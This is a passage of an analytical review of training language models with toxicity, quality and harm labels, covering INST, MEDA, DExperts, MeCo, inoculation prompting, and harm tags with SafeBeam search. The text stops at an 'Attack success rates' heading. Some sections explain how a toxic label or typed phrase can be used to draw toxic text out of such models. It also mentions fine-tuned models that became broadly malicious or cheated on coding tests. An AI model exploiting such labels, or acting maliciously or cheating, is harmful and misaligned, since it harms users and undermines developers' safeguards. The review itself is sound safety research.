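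Prabhumoye and colleagues tried two stricter filters on the smallest model with the shorter training run. Toxicity probability fell by 18.5% with the original threshold of 0.5, by 30.8% with 0.4 and by 36.8% with 0.35, while accuracy on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. All three reductions were well short of the 59.3% that INST achieved with a labelled prompt, but the 0.35 threshold gave about twice the reduction of the 0.5 threshold while removing less than 15% of the samples.

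The NVIDIA researchers set their filter's threshold at 0.35 because it would have been hard to find enough clean text to replace what a stricter filter removed. They could have used a stricter filter by repeating clean text. The corpus had 339 billion tokens, of which about 117 billion were in samples that scored below 0.1. The shorter training run used about 192 billion, so with a filter as strict as the label, the model would have seen each clean sample once or twice. Korbak and colleagues repeated their filtered data about four times, and their filter did nearly as well as labels. The NVIDIA results show that labels beat a lenient filter by a wide margin, but not how much of that margin would remain against a filter as strict as the label.

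INST's results also change the likely explanation for the weakness of the first toxicity tokens in 2020. One suspected cause was that Gehman and colleagues had labelled whole documents. INST's labels were hardly more precise, because each covered 2,000 tokens, yet they worked well on continuations of at most 20 tokens. Labels on single sentences may still be better, as Korbak and colleagues found, but the loose cut-off and the short training phase now look like more important causes.

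### How much of the data needs a label

In theory, a developer can leave most of the clean text unlabelled and lose nothing. Suppose the program labels a random share $q$ of the clean samples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean sample $x$ after the label is

$$p(x \mid \text{label}) = \frac{p(x)\, q}{p(\text{clean})\, q} = \frac{p(x)}{p(\text{clean})}$$

The share $q$ cancels out. Labelling fewer samples gives the model less practice with the label but doesn't change what the label means.

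Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this by training INST models with non-toxic labels on 11%, 50% and 90% of the clean samples, keeping the toxic labels the same. The table shows how much toxicity probability fell when the prompt was labelled.

| Share of all samples labelled non-toxic | 357 million parameters, 96 million samples | 357 million, 150 million | 1.3 billion, 96 million | 1.3 billion, 150 million |
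|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 36.8% | 27.4% | 59.6% | 51.4% |
| 17.3% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| 31.1% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 63.5% |

More labels always helped, but the larger models needed far fewer. With labels on only 7.5% of the data (3.8% non-toxic and 3.7% toxic), the 1.3-billion-parameter models got most of the benefit of full INST. This fits the theory if larger models learn a label's meaning from fewer examples. With the fewest labels, the longer training run gave worse results at both sizes, which the theory doesn't predict. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may be responsible.

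Google's PaLM 2, which Korbak and colleagues cite, also had control tokens in only part of its pretraining data.

The number of labels also seems to explain INST's lead over MEDA. In the main comparison, INST labelled 90% of the clean samples and MEDA 50%. When the researchers raised MEDA's share to 90% on the smallest model, toxicity probability fell by 59.9%, slightly more than the 59.3% for INST. They kept MEDA at 50% because its average over all their tests was better at that share, but that average included bias-detection tests on which models this small performed close to chance. So the results give little reason to think that a written instruction reduces toxicity more than a score does.

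### Two coarse scores instead of exact ones

MEDA rounds toxicity scores heavily, so a sample that scored 0.03 gets "toxicity: 0.1" and one that scored 0.8 gets "toxicity: 0.5". Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried scores to two decimal places. Although these contain more information, they reduced toxicity probability by only 7%, compared with 36% for the rounded scores, and expected maximum toxicity by 5%, compared with 22%.

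They give no explanation. One likely reason is that two labels set up a contrast that appears millions of times in training, whereas exact scores spread the same samples over dozens of labels. The model then has to learn that 0.03 and 0.04 mean nearly the same thing. The differences between such scores are also mostly noise, as the test with the ten documents showed. But having fewer samples per label can't be the whole explanation. The ten possible scores below 0.1 would each have marked about 1.7% of the samples on average, and INST achieved a reduction much larger than 7% on the same model with three wordings that each marked about 1.3%.

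The choice of score for the prompt may matter more. If the researchers tested the exact-score model with "toxicity: 0.1", as they did with MEDA, they used a label that appeared rarely or never in its training data, because the clean samples carried scores such as 0.03 and 0.07. The prompt would then have been little better than a plain one. The detailed results for the same model and training run also give MEDA a reduction of 49.8%, which conflicts with the 36% figure. The safest conclusion is that a label works when that exact label appears many times in the training data.

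### Accuracy and bias detection

The labels had almost no effect on accuracy in five tests: LAMBADA, three tests of common sense, and one test of whether a statement follows from another. Each prompt included 15 to 50 solved examples.

| Parameters, training samples | Standard pretraining | Filtering | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 357 million, 150 million | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
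| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 52.6 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 54.4 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 64.9 | 64.8 | – | 65.3 |

These tests used plain prompts, so the table shows that training with labels did no damage, but it doesn't show how accurate the models are when the non-toxic label is added to the prompt, which is how a developer would use them. The only evidence on that point is a test in which the four smaller models turned structured data into sentences. The label made no clear difference there, with average changes of +0.5% for MEDA and +2.0% for INST.

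Prabhumoye and colleagues expected filtering to make models worse at recognising offensive text, which they gave as a reason to prefer labels. They tested this on four tasks, such as judging whether a post is offensive or whether an insult is intentional, and measured the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random offensive post above a random inoffensive one, so guessing scores 50. In the four smaller models, average AUC rose by 2.5% with filtering, 1.4% with MEDA and 1.3% with INST. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST scored 61.7, filtering 61.0 and standard pretraining 54.7.

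The filtered models, trained on data whose most toxic samples had been replaced with clean ones, did at least as well overall as the labelled models, so these results don't support the idea that a model must see labelled abuse to recognise it. The researchers suggest that a filtered model may assign lower probability to toxic sentences, and that this helps it distinguish them from non-toxic ones. However, most of the smaller models scored between 50 and 55, so they could barely do the task, and differences of a point or two mean little.

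The one result that seems to show harm from filtering has the same weakness. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained another 357-million-parameter model after deleting the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5, this time without replacing them. Compared with its unfiltered baseline, it lost 1% on the accuracy tests and 8% on bias detection, while toxicity probability fell by only 4.6%. If that baseline scored about 50 on bias detection, like the other models of its size, it was only guessing and had no ability to lose, and an 8% loss would bring it to about 46, which is worse than guessing. The MEDA model with the most labels lost 6% on the same tasks although the researchers had deleted nothing from its training data, so a swing of this size is probably chance. The filter also removed too little text for the shortage to do much harm.

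### Comparison with DExperts

The strongest rival in the literature was a steering method. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined the model they wanted to steer with two others, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If $P$ is the main model's probability for the next token $x_t$, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the method picks tokens according to

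$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$, which was 2 in the toxicity tests, sets how strongly the method steers. At that value, a word that is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert has its weight cut to a quarter. A word that is equally likely under both keeps its weight, so the method mostly leaves neutral text alone.

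Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the toxic half of the data. When Liu and colleagues generated text with the non-toxic expert alone, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for unchanged GPT-2. With the anti-expert but no separate expert, it was 19.1%, and with both it was 12.8%. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method. These results are good evidence for a premise DExperts shares with conditional training, that modeling toxic text helps in avoiding it.

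DExperts reduces toxicity but makes a model slower and less accurate. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a 1.3-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Toxicity probability fell from 59% to 18%, but average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.2%, perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled, and the model took three times as long to generate text. Its accuracy and perplexity were worse than those of an unsteered model a tenth of its size.

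Prabhumoye and colleagues compared these figures with their own. DExperts cut toxicity probability by 69.5% and accuracy by 15%, while INST, on a model of the same size, cut toxicity probability by 63.5% and accuracy by 1.3%. They concluded that steering methods like DExperts are unusable for general language tasks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the accuracy tests used different conditions for the two methods. DExperts was switched on during its tests, while the INST model had no label in its prompts. Developers can also switch DExperts off for tasks with no risk of abuse, which restores the main model's full accuracy. A fair comparison would use INST's accuracy with the non-toxic label in the prompt, which the researchers did not measure. INST is clearly faster, since it adds only a few words to the prompt.

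The 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability before any treatment also differed, at 59% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 37% in those of Prabhumoye and colleagues, although both teams drew on the same collection of text and used the same prompts. Changes to Perspective may be one cause. Wang and colleagues scored their outputs before May 2022, and Pozzobon and colleagues found that the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of 37 models when they rescored a benchmark that was only about six months old. Different settings for choosing tokens may be another cause. Prabhumoye and colleagues compared percentage reductions for this reason, but equal percentage reductions may not be equivalent when one baseline is so much higher.

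*UniDetox* (2025) reports that DExperts performed poorly on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, but better on two other models of similar size. Results on one model therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

Wang and colleagues' main method, fine-tuning, is a more useful comparison because its results show a trend with model size. They had each model generate text, then trained the model on the less toxic half. Toxicity probability fell from 57% to 30% in a model of 126 million parameters, a cut of almost half, but only from 59% to 43% in one of 530 billion. Larger models were no more toxic to begin with, but they were harder to correct. INST's effect instead grew with size on the longer training runs, from 59.7% at 357 million parameters to 63.5% at 1.3 billion and 69.5% at 8.3 billion. These are only three runs over a much narrower range of sizes, but they fit the argument that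 labels in pretraining become more valuable as models grow.

All of these toxicity figures are based on Perspective scores. For INST and MEDA, Perspective was used both to label the data and to evaluate the output, so its errors, including its bias against African American English, affect both. Prabhumoye and colleagues used no human raters, citing Wang and colleagues' finding of a 0.97 correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores. But that correlation was calculated from the averages of 19 models, none of which had been trained with labels. It shows that Perspective can rank such models by toxicity, but is weaker evidence that its scores are reliable for a model trained to write text that Perspective scores below 0.1.

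### Using the label to get toxic text

A model that learns to write non-toxic text after one label also learns to write toxic text after the other. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their models would write toxic text after the toxic label, though they do not report how much. Liu and colleagues make the same point about every method that controls toxicity. In DExperts, for instance, a negative $\alpha$ would favour words that the anti-expert scores higher than the expert does.

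The choice of threshold affects how serious the problem is, because a label that identifies toxic text more precisely is also more effective for requesting it. Only the worst 4.14% of samples could get NVIDIA's toxic label, so a model that had learned perfectly would write such text 24 times as often after that label. The "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues, which marked nearly all sentences, would have almost no such effect.

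A developer could avoid this by labelling only the non-toxic samples. In the ideal case the non-toxic label would work just as well, because its meaning depends only on the samples that carry it. But all the toxic samples would then stay in the unlabelled text, and the model would lose the small improvement it showed with plain prompts. The NVIDIA procedure allows this setting, but the researchers do not report testing it.

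The form of the label matters too when a company runs the model and users only send it text. Anyone can type "This is a toxic post", and the company can't remove those words from the model's vocabulary because they're used in ordinary sentences. It could reject prompts that contain the exact phrase, but a rewording might also work, and the rule would block harmless messages, such as a moderator's question about a post. MEDA's "toxicity: 0.5" has the same weakness. A user might also put a toxic instruction after the company's non-toxic one, and the published tests don't show which the model would follow.

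A reserved token is easier to keep out of user input because it never occurs in ordinary text. The company can strip it from everything users send, or set up its software so that typed characters never turn into the token. This check on user input is separate from the block that Korbak and colleagues put on the model's own output.

Neither reserved tokens nor written instructions offer much protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can put any token in front of a prompt. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the toxic tokens' entries before release, which would at least make misuse harder for models that use reserved tokens, but wouldn't work for written instructions because they have no entries of their own to delete.

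## Models trained with labels and used without them, 2025 and 2026

Many people who use a language model do not know how its developers labelled the training data, so they will not put a label in their prompts. Prabhumoye and colleagues' INST models lost most of their advantage when prompts had no label. Since 2025, several teams have studied how a missing label affects a model's abilities. Most of them labelled text by source or quality, so their results apply only indirectly to toxicity labels.

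### Web addresses as labels

Interest in source labels grew partly out of an experiment on memory. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they stored. In one test, seven eighths of the text was junk, meaning biographies of people who appeared too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. Each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, as it had without the junk, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. In the main version of this test, putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced that loss to a factor of two. Marking all the junk instead also worked, and the token is sometimes misremembered as a junk marker.

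Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that web addresses could do the same job in real training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this with a method they called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org.
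2. The model reads the address, but training rewards it only for predicting the document.
3. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses.

MeCo omits the part of conditional training that teaches a model to predict the label, so the model never learns how common each address is. Gao and colleagues found in early trials that training models to predict the addresses made them slightly worse.

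The main MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data.

That one-point gain is weak evidence by itself. More than half of it comes from one test, OpenBookQA, on which the standard model's score varied between 44% and 50% during training, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. But MeCo also scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher at three other model sizes and on two other text collections, so a small real benefit is likely.

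The unlabelled final phase was essential. The table shows how models trained on different text did on prompts without an address. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
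| 90% with addresses, 10% without, mixed | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 |

A model trained only on text labelled with an address did little better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four possible answers. These two tests account for about three quarters of its overall loss. Using unlabelled text for a tenth of training prevented the damage, and it made little difference whether that text came at the end or throughout. Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of their sentences unlabelled, and nobody has tested whether that is enough.

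### What the unlabelled text teaches

A developer using toxicity labels would also have to decide which text to leave unlabelled. MeCo's final phase uses an ordinary sample of documents. If the developer did the same, a model that learned perfectly would treat an unlabelled prompt as ordinary web text and write insults at their usual rate. The recipe would protect the model's abilities, but anyone who prompted it without a label would lose the benefit of the labels.

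The obvious remedy is to choose clean text for the unlabelled part. Because that part is only a tenth of the training data, a developer could take it from the cleanest tenth of a large collection without repeating any documents. The toxic text would stay in the other 90%, with its label. A strict filter would still have drawbacks, since the model would learn its default style from a narrow set of texts, and a biased classifier would exclude minority dialects from that set. Gao and colleagues didn't test any version of this because toxicity was a side question for them.

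### Wikipedia's address in place of a toxicity label

Gao and colleagues tested whether a web address could make the output less toxic. They repeated Korbak and colleagues' test, in which Detoxify scores texts that the model writes without a prompt. Putting en.wikipedia.org at the start lowered the average toxicity score of both the standard model and the MeCo model, and the effect was stronger on MeCo. They describe the reduction from the standard model without an address to MeCo with one as several-fold.

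The standard model improved even though it had never trained with addresses as labels. Presumably, Wikipedia's address appeared in ordinary web pages in its training data, and the model learned what sort of writing goes with it. A label written in ordinary words, such as INST's, can therefore get some of its effect from what the words already mean.

This test also avoids the circular evaluation that weakens most earlier results, because Detoxify had no part in the labelling.

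Source is a crude stand-in for toxicity, though. A model that perfectly follows Wikipedia's address writes insults at Wikipedia's low rate, but it also takes on Wikipedia's topics and tone, which would be awkward in a chatbot or a short story. The test also used no prompts, so it did not cover prompted generation, where CTRL's Wikipedia code had already made little difference.

Changing the address also changed how well the model answered questions. Without solved examples in the prompt, MeCo scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA, 53.6% when given the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% when given that of a trivia website. With an invented address chosen to suit each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, MeCo's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's hardly changed. So a label in the prompt need not reduce accuracy, at least when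 it names a source that suits the task. All of these tests came after the final training phase, so the labels still affected the model after 16 billion tokens of unlabelled text.

### An artificial language with known labels

It is hard to tell from real web text why a missing label hurts, because nobody knows exactly what information a web address adds. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an artificial language built from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Each grammar starts from a single symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, five times over, so a finished sequence has 32 to 243 symbols.

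At each of the five levels, the program picked one of two sets of rules at random, which gives 32 possible grammars. The labels identified the set used at the first level, the first three levels or all five. Half of the training sequences carried these labels, and the other half had blank tokens in their place. In the main tests, every sequence had blanks.

Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table shows the share of grammatical continuations.

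| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five levels of labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts, they caught up, and labels for one or three levels gave a modest advantage, but labels for all five gave essentially none.

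Their explanation starts from how a model should continue a prompt $x$ when it doesn't know the label $j$. The probability of a continuation $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x)$$

When the label is missing, the model has to infer which labels are likely from the prompt and average its predictions for each. Labelled examples train it only to predict text when the label is known, so they give it no practice at inferring labels. A long prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the model can benefit from what it learned about each label. A short prompt leaves several labels plausible, and a model with too little training in inferring them does badly.

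To check this, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct labels from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers were about as accurate as guessing on the models trained with three or five levels of labels, and clearly better than guessing on the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

The accuracy of zero at five tokens probably overstates the failure. At that position, the models trained with no labels and with all five levels predicted the next token almost equally well (losses of 0.8867 and 0.8866), which is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 81% and zero. One-token prompts gave an average accuracy of 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.400, as expected if one run in five got everything right and the others got everything wrong. The models may have continued identical prompts in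 identical ways, in which case the short-prompt results come from few distinct outputs. The classifier results don't have this problem and also suggest that short prompts are difficult, so the difficulty seems real, though its size is uncertain.

For toxicity, a model's failure to infer the label might even help. Suppose 4% of training text is hostile and a certain opening is ten times as common in hostile text as in other text. By Bayes' rule, a text with this opening has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.96), or about 29%, chance of being hostile. A model that makes this inference will often continue with an insult, while one that can't would stay closer to the 4% rate and write fewer insults, though perhaps also worse replies. The short prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would suit a test of this idea. But a single slur reveals more about a text than five symbols reveal about an artificial grammar, so the effect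 could be small.

### Prompt length and fine-grained labels on real text

The dependence on prompt length also appears with real web pages. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For one model, they put the full web address before 90% of the documents and an empty label before the rest. With five solved examples in each test prompt, this model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for standard pretraining. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They also tried MeCo and found no gain, with averages of 46.7% with the examples and 46.2% without them. MeCo evidently doesn't always help, though differences in data and test software may explain the conflict with Gao and colleagues.

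Fan and colleagues also labelled documents with a quality score, which is the label in these studies most similar to a toxicity score. A classifier rated each page for educational value, and the label gave that rating as a whole number. The model trained with these labels did no better than one with standard pretraining when the prompt included five examples (46.6%), and somewhat worse when it included none (45.8%).

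Finer scores helped in a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the three whole-number scores with scores at least ten times as precise. The average rose to 47.3%, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard pretraining on 100 billion. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact toxicity scores worked far worse than rounded ones, but they measured control over the output rather than speed of learning. Control requires labels that the model has seen very often, which favours a few coarse ones, while faster learning requires labels that carry specific information about the coming text. "Good" and "bad" tokens are about as coarse as labels can be, so they are unlikely to reduce the amount of training data needed in the way Gao and colleagues found.

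Gao and colleagues got the same 56.7% average when they replaced each address with a random string, so the gain did not depend on what the addresses meant. Keeping only the suffix, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2%. Labels apparently help a model learn by sorting documents into many small groups.

In the follow-up, Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the document, so that the model learned to infer it from the text, the step that Higuchi and colleagues found to be weak. The model then needed no special marker in the prompt when used. Coarse quality scores gave 47.1% when placed after the document, compared with 46.6% when placed before it. The difference is small, but it suggests that learning to predict a coarse label can help a model more than reading one.

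By 2026, developers were using labels of this kind to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. Its developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of every training example. They first trained the model to predict the labels as well as the text, then stopped counting errors on the labels, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use them.

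### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, relies on the missing label that the studies above treat as a problem. A developer fine-tunes a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, each with an instruction that asks for that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the behaviour less often than if it had learned from the same examples without the instruction.

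Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model mostly answered in English when used without that sentence, but still often wrote in capitals.

A second experiment is closer to toxicity labelling, because only some of the data was unwanted. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues put the Spanish instruction before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French.

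Bayes' rule predicts this result if a model treats the absence of a label as a label. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' data, 4.14% of the samples were toxic. Labelling 90% of those and nothing else would leave the unlabelled data 0.43% toxic, so a perfect learner would write about a tenth as much toxic text when the prompt has no label. However, toxic text is harder to recognise than Spanish, and Tan and colleagues did not use a hostile prompt to pull the model back towards the labelled half.

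Another proposed explanation for why the instruction works is that it makes the training text more probable to the model, and training changes a model most when the text is improbable. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001, its loss on that word is 6.9. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, so training should do little to make the model more likely to speak Spanish in general.

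Their experiments with different instructions fit this account. An instruction that described the malice or the faulty code stopped a model fine-tuned on insecure code from becoming broadly malicious, but a meaningless string did not. A label in fine-tuning thus seems to need a meaning that the model already knows, whereas in pretraining even random strings worked for Gao and colleagues. The model can learn that meaning in earlier training. After Tan and colleagues taught another model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the plain instruction, although a similar test with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

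Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on toxicity in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They took 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds, choosing ones that were both persuasive and toxic, and fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, an open base model, to write such replies. For inoculation, each training prompt included a request for a mean or harassing reply. The comparison model was trained with plain prompts, and its test prompts included an instruction to behave well.

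Models trained with four of the five inoculation instructions scored lower for harassment on OpenAI's moderation classifier than the comparison model. Stronger wording helped more, with "very mean and disrespectful" lowering scores further than "harassing". The instruction that failed was to write a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", a phrase that a base model may not have associated with abuse. The models also scored slightly higher for persuasiveness, though Wichers and colleagues suspect that the language model judging it preferred politer replies.

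This experiment is harsher than a developer's usual situation because the model trained only on replies chosen for toxicity. Applying the same instruction to every example avoids having to score each one, but if the data are mostly harmless, the instruction doesn't match most of the examples. Wichers and colleagues checked this by inoculating clean data. They saw no significant loss on the tasks, though the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

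A label for bad text can also make such text easier to request, as with the toxic labels in pretraining. Inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. It did not do so in the Reddit model, which scored lower on harassment even when asked to be mean. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, inoculated models still behaved maliciously after some instructions that had not appeared in training, and very rarely without any instruction. Early results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection from inoculation weakens with longer training.

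The proposed mechanism also has exceptions. In most of Wichers and colleagues' tests, instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training also suppressed it better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69 for the Reddit replies. But in one coding test, the instructions suppressed cheating even though none of them had made the model cheat before training. They may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear.

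*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions often failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour in its tests on harmful advice, possibly because the models had learned to refuse harmful requests. This difficulty matters more for current chatbots. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor", did better. A "bad" token learned in pretraining might avoid the problem, because it would already have a meaning and would not be a request the model could refuse. None of these teams tried combining the two methods.

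## Harm tags inside the text, 2025 and 2026

Inoculation prompting helps people who use no label, but most other forms of conditional training require someone to put the right token or sentence before the prompt. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Safety Pretraining* by training the model to predict the label. They scattered a control token, the harm tag, through harmful training text. If the trained model gives the tag a high probability as the next token, the text so far resembles that harmful text, and a program can use the probability to pick a safer continuation.

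Harm in this work covers much more than toxicity. It includes harassment and discrimination, but also hacking, fraud, disinformation and sexual content, even when politely worded. The main results measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence of how often it writes insults.

### How the tags get into the text

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Two classifiers score each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that follows a written scoring guide, and the other is a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task.
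2. The program keeps the higher of the two scores.
3. If the text counts as unsafe, the program goes through it word by word and inserts the tag before a word with a probability of 5%.
4. Safe text never gets a tag.
5. The model trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, so it learns to predict the tags along with the words.

A harmful passage of 400 words ends up with about 20 tags.

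Keeping the higher score catches more harmful text, as intended, but also tags more harmless text. Language models can make odd mistakes as safety raters. Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model that Maini and colleagues also tried as a scorer, gave 4 out of 5 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The smaller classifier's training data included 3,000 comments from Jigsaw's collection that raters had called toxic, so the tags also partly reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

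### The tag as a detector

Unlike a "good" or "bad" token in front of a sentence, the harm tag describes the text around it, and nobody has to type it. Let $y$ be the text so far, at a point where a new word could begin. A model that had learned the tagged data perfectly would predict the tag with probability

$$p(\text{tag} \mid y) = 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid y)$$

because the program inserts tags at 5% of the positions in harmful text and at none in safe text. The tag's probability therefore runs from 0 to 0.05. A value of 0.04 would mean that the text is 80% likely to come from a harmful document.

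This reading has a weakness in long texts. In training, a harmful passage of any length nearly always contains tags, so a long stretch without one is evidence that the text is safe. When people use the model, though, their prompts contain no tags. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ positions without a tag,

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid y)}{p(\text{safe} \mid y)} = \frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{words alone})}{p(\text{safe} \mid \text{words alone})} \times 0.95^n$$

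After 100 words the last factor is about 0.006. If the words alone made a text 99% likely to be harmful, a perfect learner would now assign it a probability of only 37%. Real models do not learn their data this exactly, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed tag probability might work less well late in a conversation. Comparing several continuations of the same length avoids the problem, because the factor is nearly the same for all of them.

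In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues replace the tag with short written reflections on safety, which they insert regularly into the pretraining text. The model learns to judge the text before each reflection. If safe passages get reflections too, the absence of a warning no longer suggests that a text is safe. However, reflections add many more tokens than tags do.

As with a "bad" token, a company would have to strip the tag from users' prompts, because its presence makes a harmful continuation more likely.

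### SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues use the tag in a search procedure called SafeBeam, which adapts an older method, beam search. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations, called beams, instead of writing a single text. At each step it extends every beam with several likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check in the middle:

1. The program extends each of its $k$ beams with the $N$ most probable next tokens.
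2. It runs the model on every extended beam and reads off the probability that the next token is the harm tag.
3. It discards the half of the beams with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the $k$ most probable of the others and returns to step 1.

At the end, the program outputs the most probable beam.

In an invented example, the prompt is "The neighbours complained about the noise again, so I", and the search keeps one of four extended beams ($k = 1$). The last column shows the tag's probability divided by 0.05.

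| Beam | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag | Implied chance that the text is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "called them worthless" | 0.40 | 0.041 | 82% |
| "threatened to" | 0.25 | 0.022 | 44% |
| "turned the music down" | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4% |
| "apologised to them" | 0.15 | 0.001 | 2% |

Ordinary beam search would keep the insult, because it is the most probable text. SafeBeam discards the first two beams and then keeps "turned the music down". The apology has a slightly lower tag probability, but SafeBeam ranks the beams that pass the check only by the probability of their text.

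SafeBeam discards half of the beams whatever their scores. If a hostile prompt gave all four beams tag probabilities between 0.040 and 0.048, the search would still keep two of them, each at least 80% likely to be harmful. After a harmless prompt, it discards half of the beams because of meaningless differences, and could lose the best answer. A fixed limit would avoid both problems but be affected by the drift in long texts.

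The published algorithm also seems to have a gap, because it does not exclude a beam that ends in the tag itself. The training text never has two tags in a row, so a well-trained model would give such a beam almost no chance of a second tag, and the beam would pass the check. A developer can prevent this by blocking the tag or by ending the answer when it appears.

### What SafeBeam costs

Each check is lightweight, as Maini and colleagues say, but together the checks add substantial computation. Ordinary sampling runs the model once for each new token, and beam search with $k$ beams runs it $k$ times. SafeBeam has to run the model on every extended beam before it can discard any, which takes $k \times N$ runs per token. The runs for the surviving beams also produce the predictions for the next step, so SafeBeam doesn't have to repeat them.

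Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 10 beams and answers of 256 tokens in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by five of the same researchers. $N$ must be at least 2, because otherwise discarding half would leave fewer than 10 beams. The table gives the approximate number of runs for one answer.

| Method | Runs per token | Runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
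| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 256 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 10 | 2,560 |
| SafeBeam, 10 beams, $N = 2$ | 20 | 5,120 |
| SafeBeam, 10 beams, $N = 10$ | 100 | 25,600 |

SafeBeam therefore needs roughly 20 to 100 times as much computation as sampling. That is comparable to PPLM, which took about 70 times as long as GPT-2 alone. Processing the beams in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

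Monitoring the tag's probability while the model generates a single answer adds almost no computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token. A developer could sample one answer normally and intervene only when the tag becomes likely. This would need far less computation than SafeBeam, but it would depend on the tag's absolute probability.

### Attack success rates

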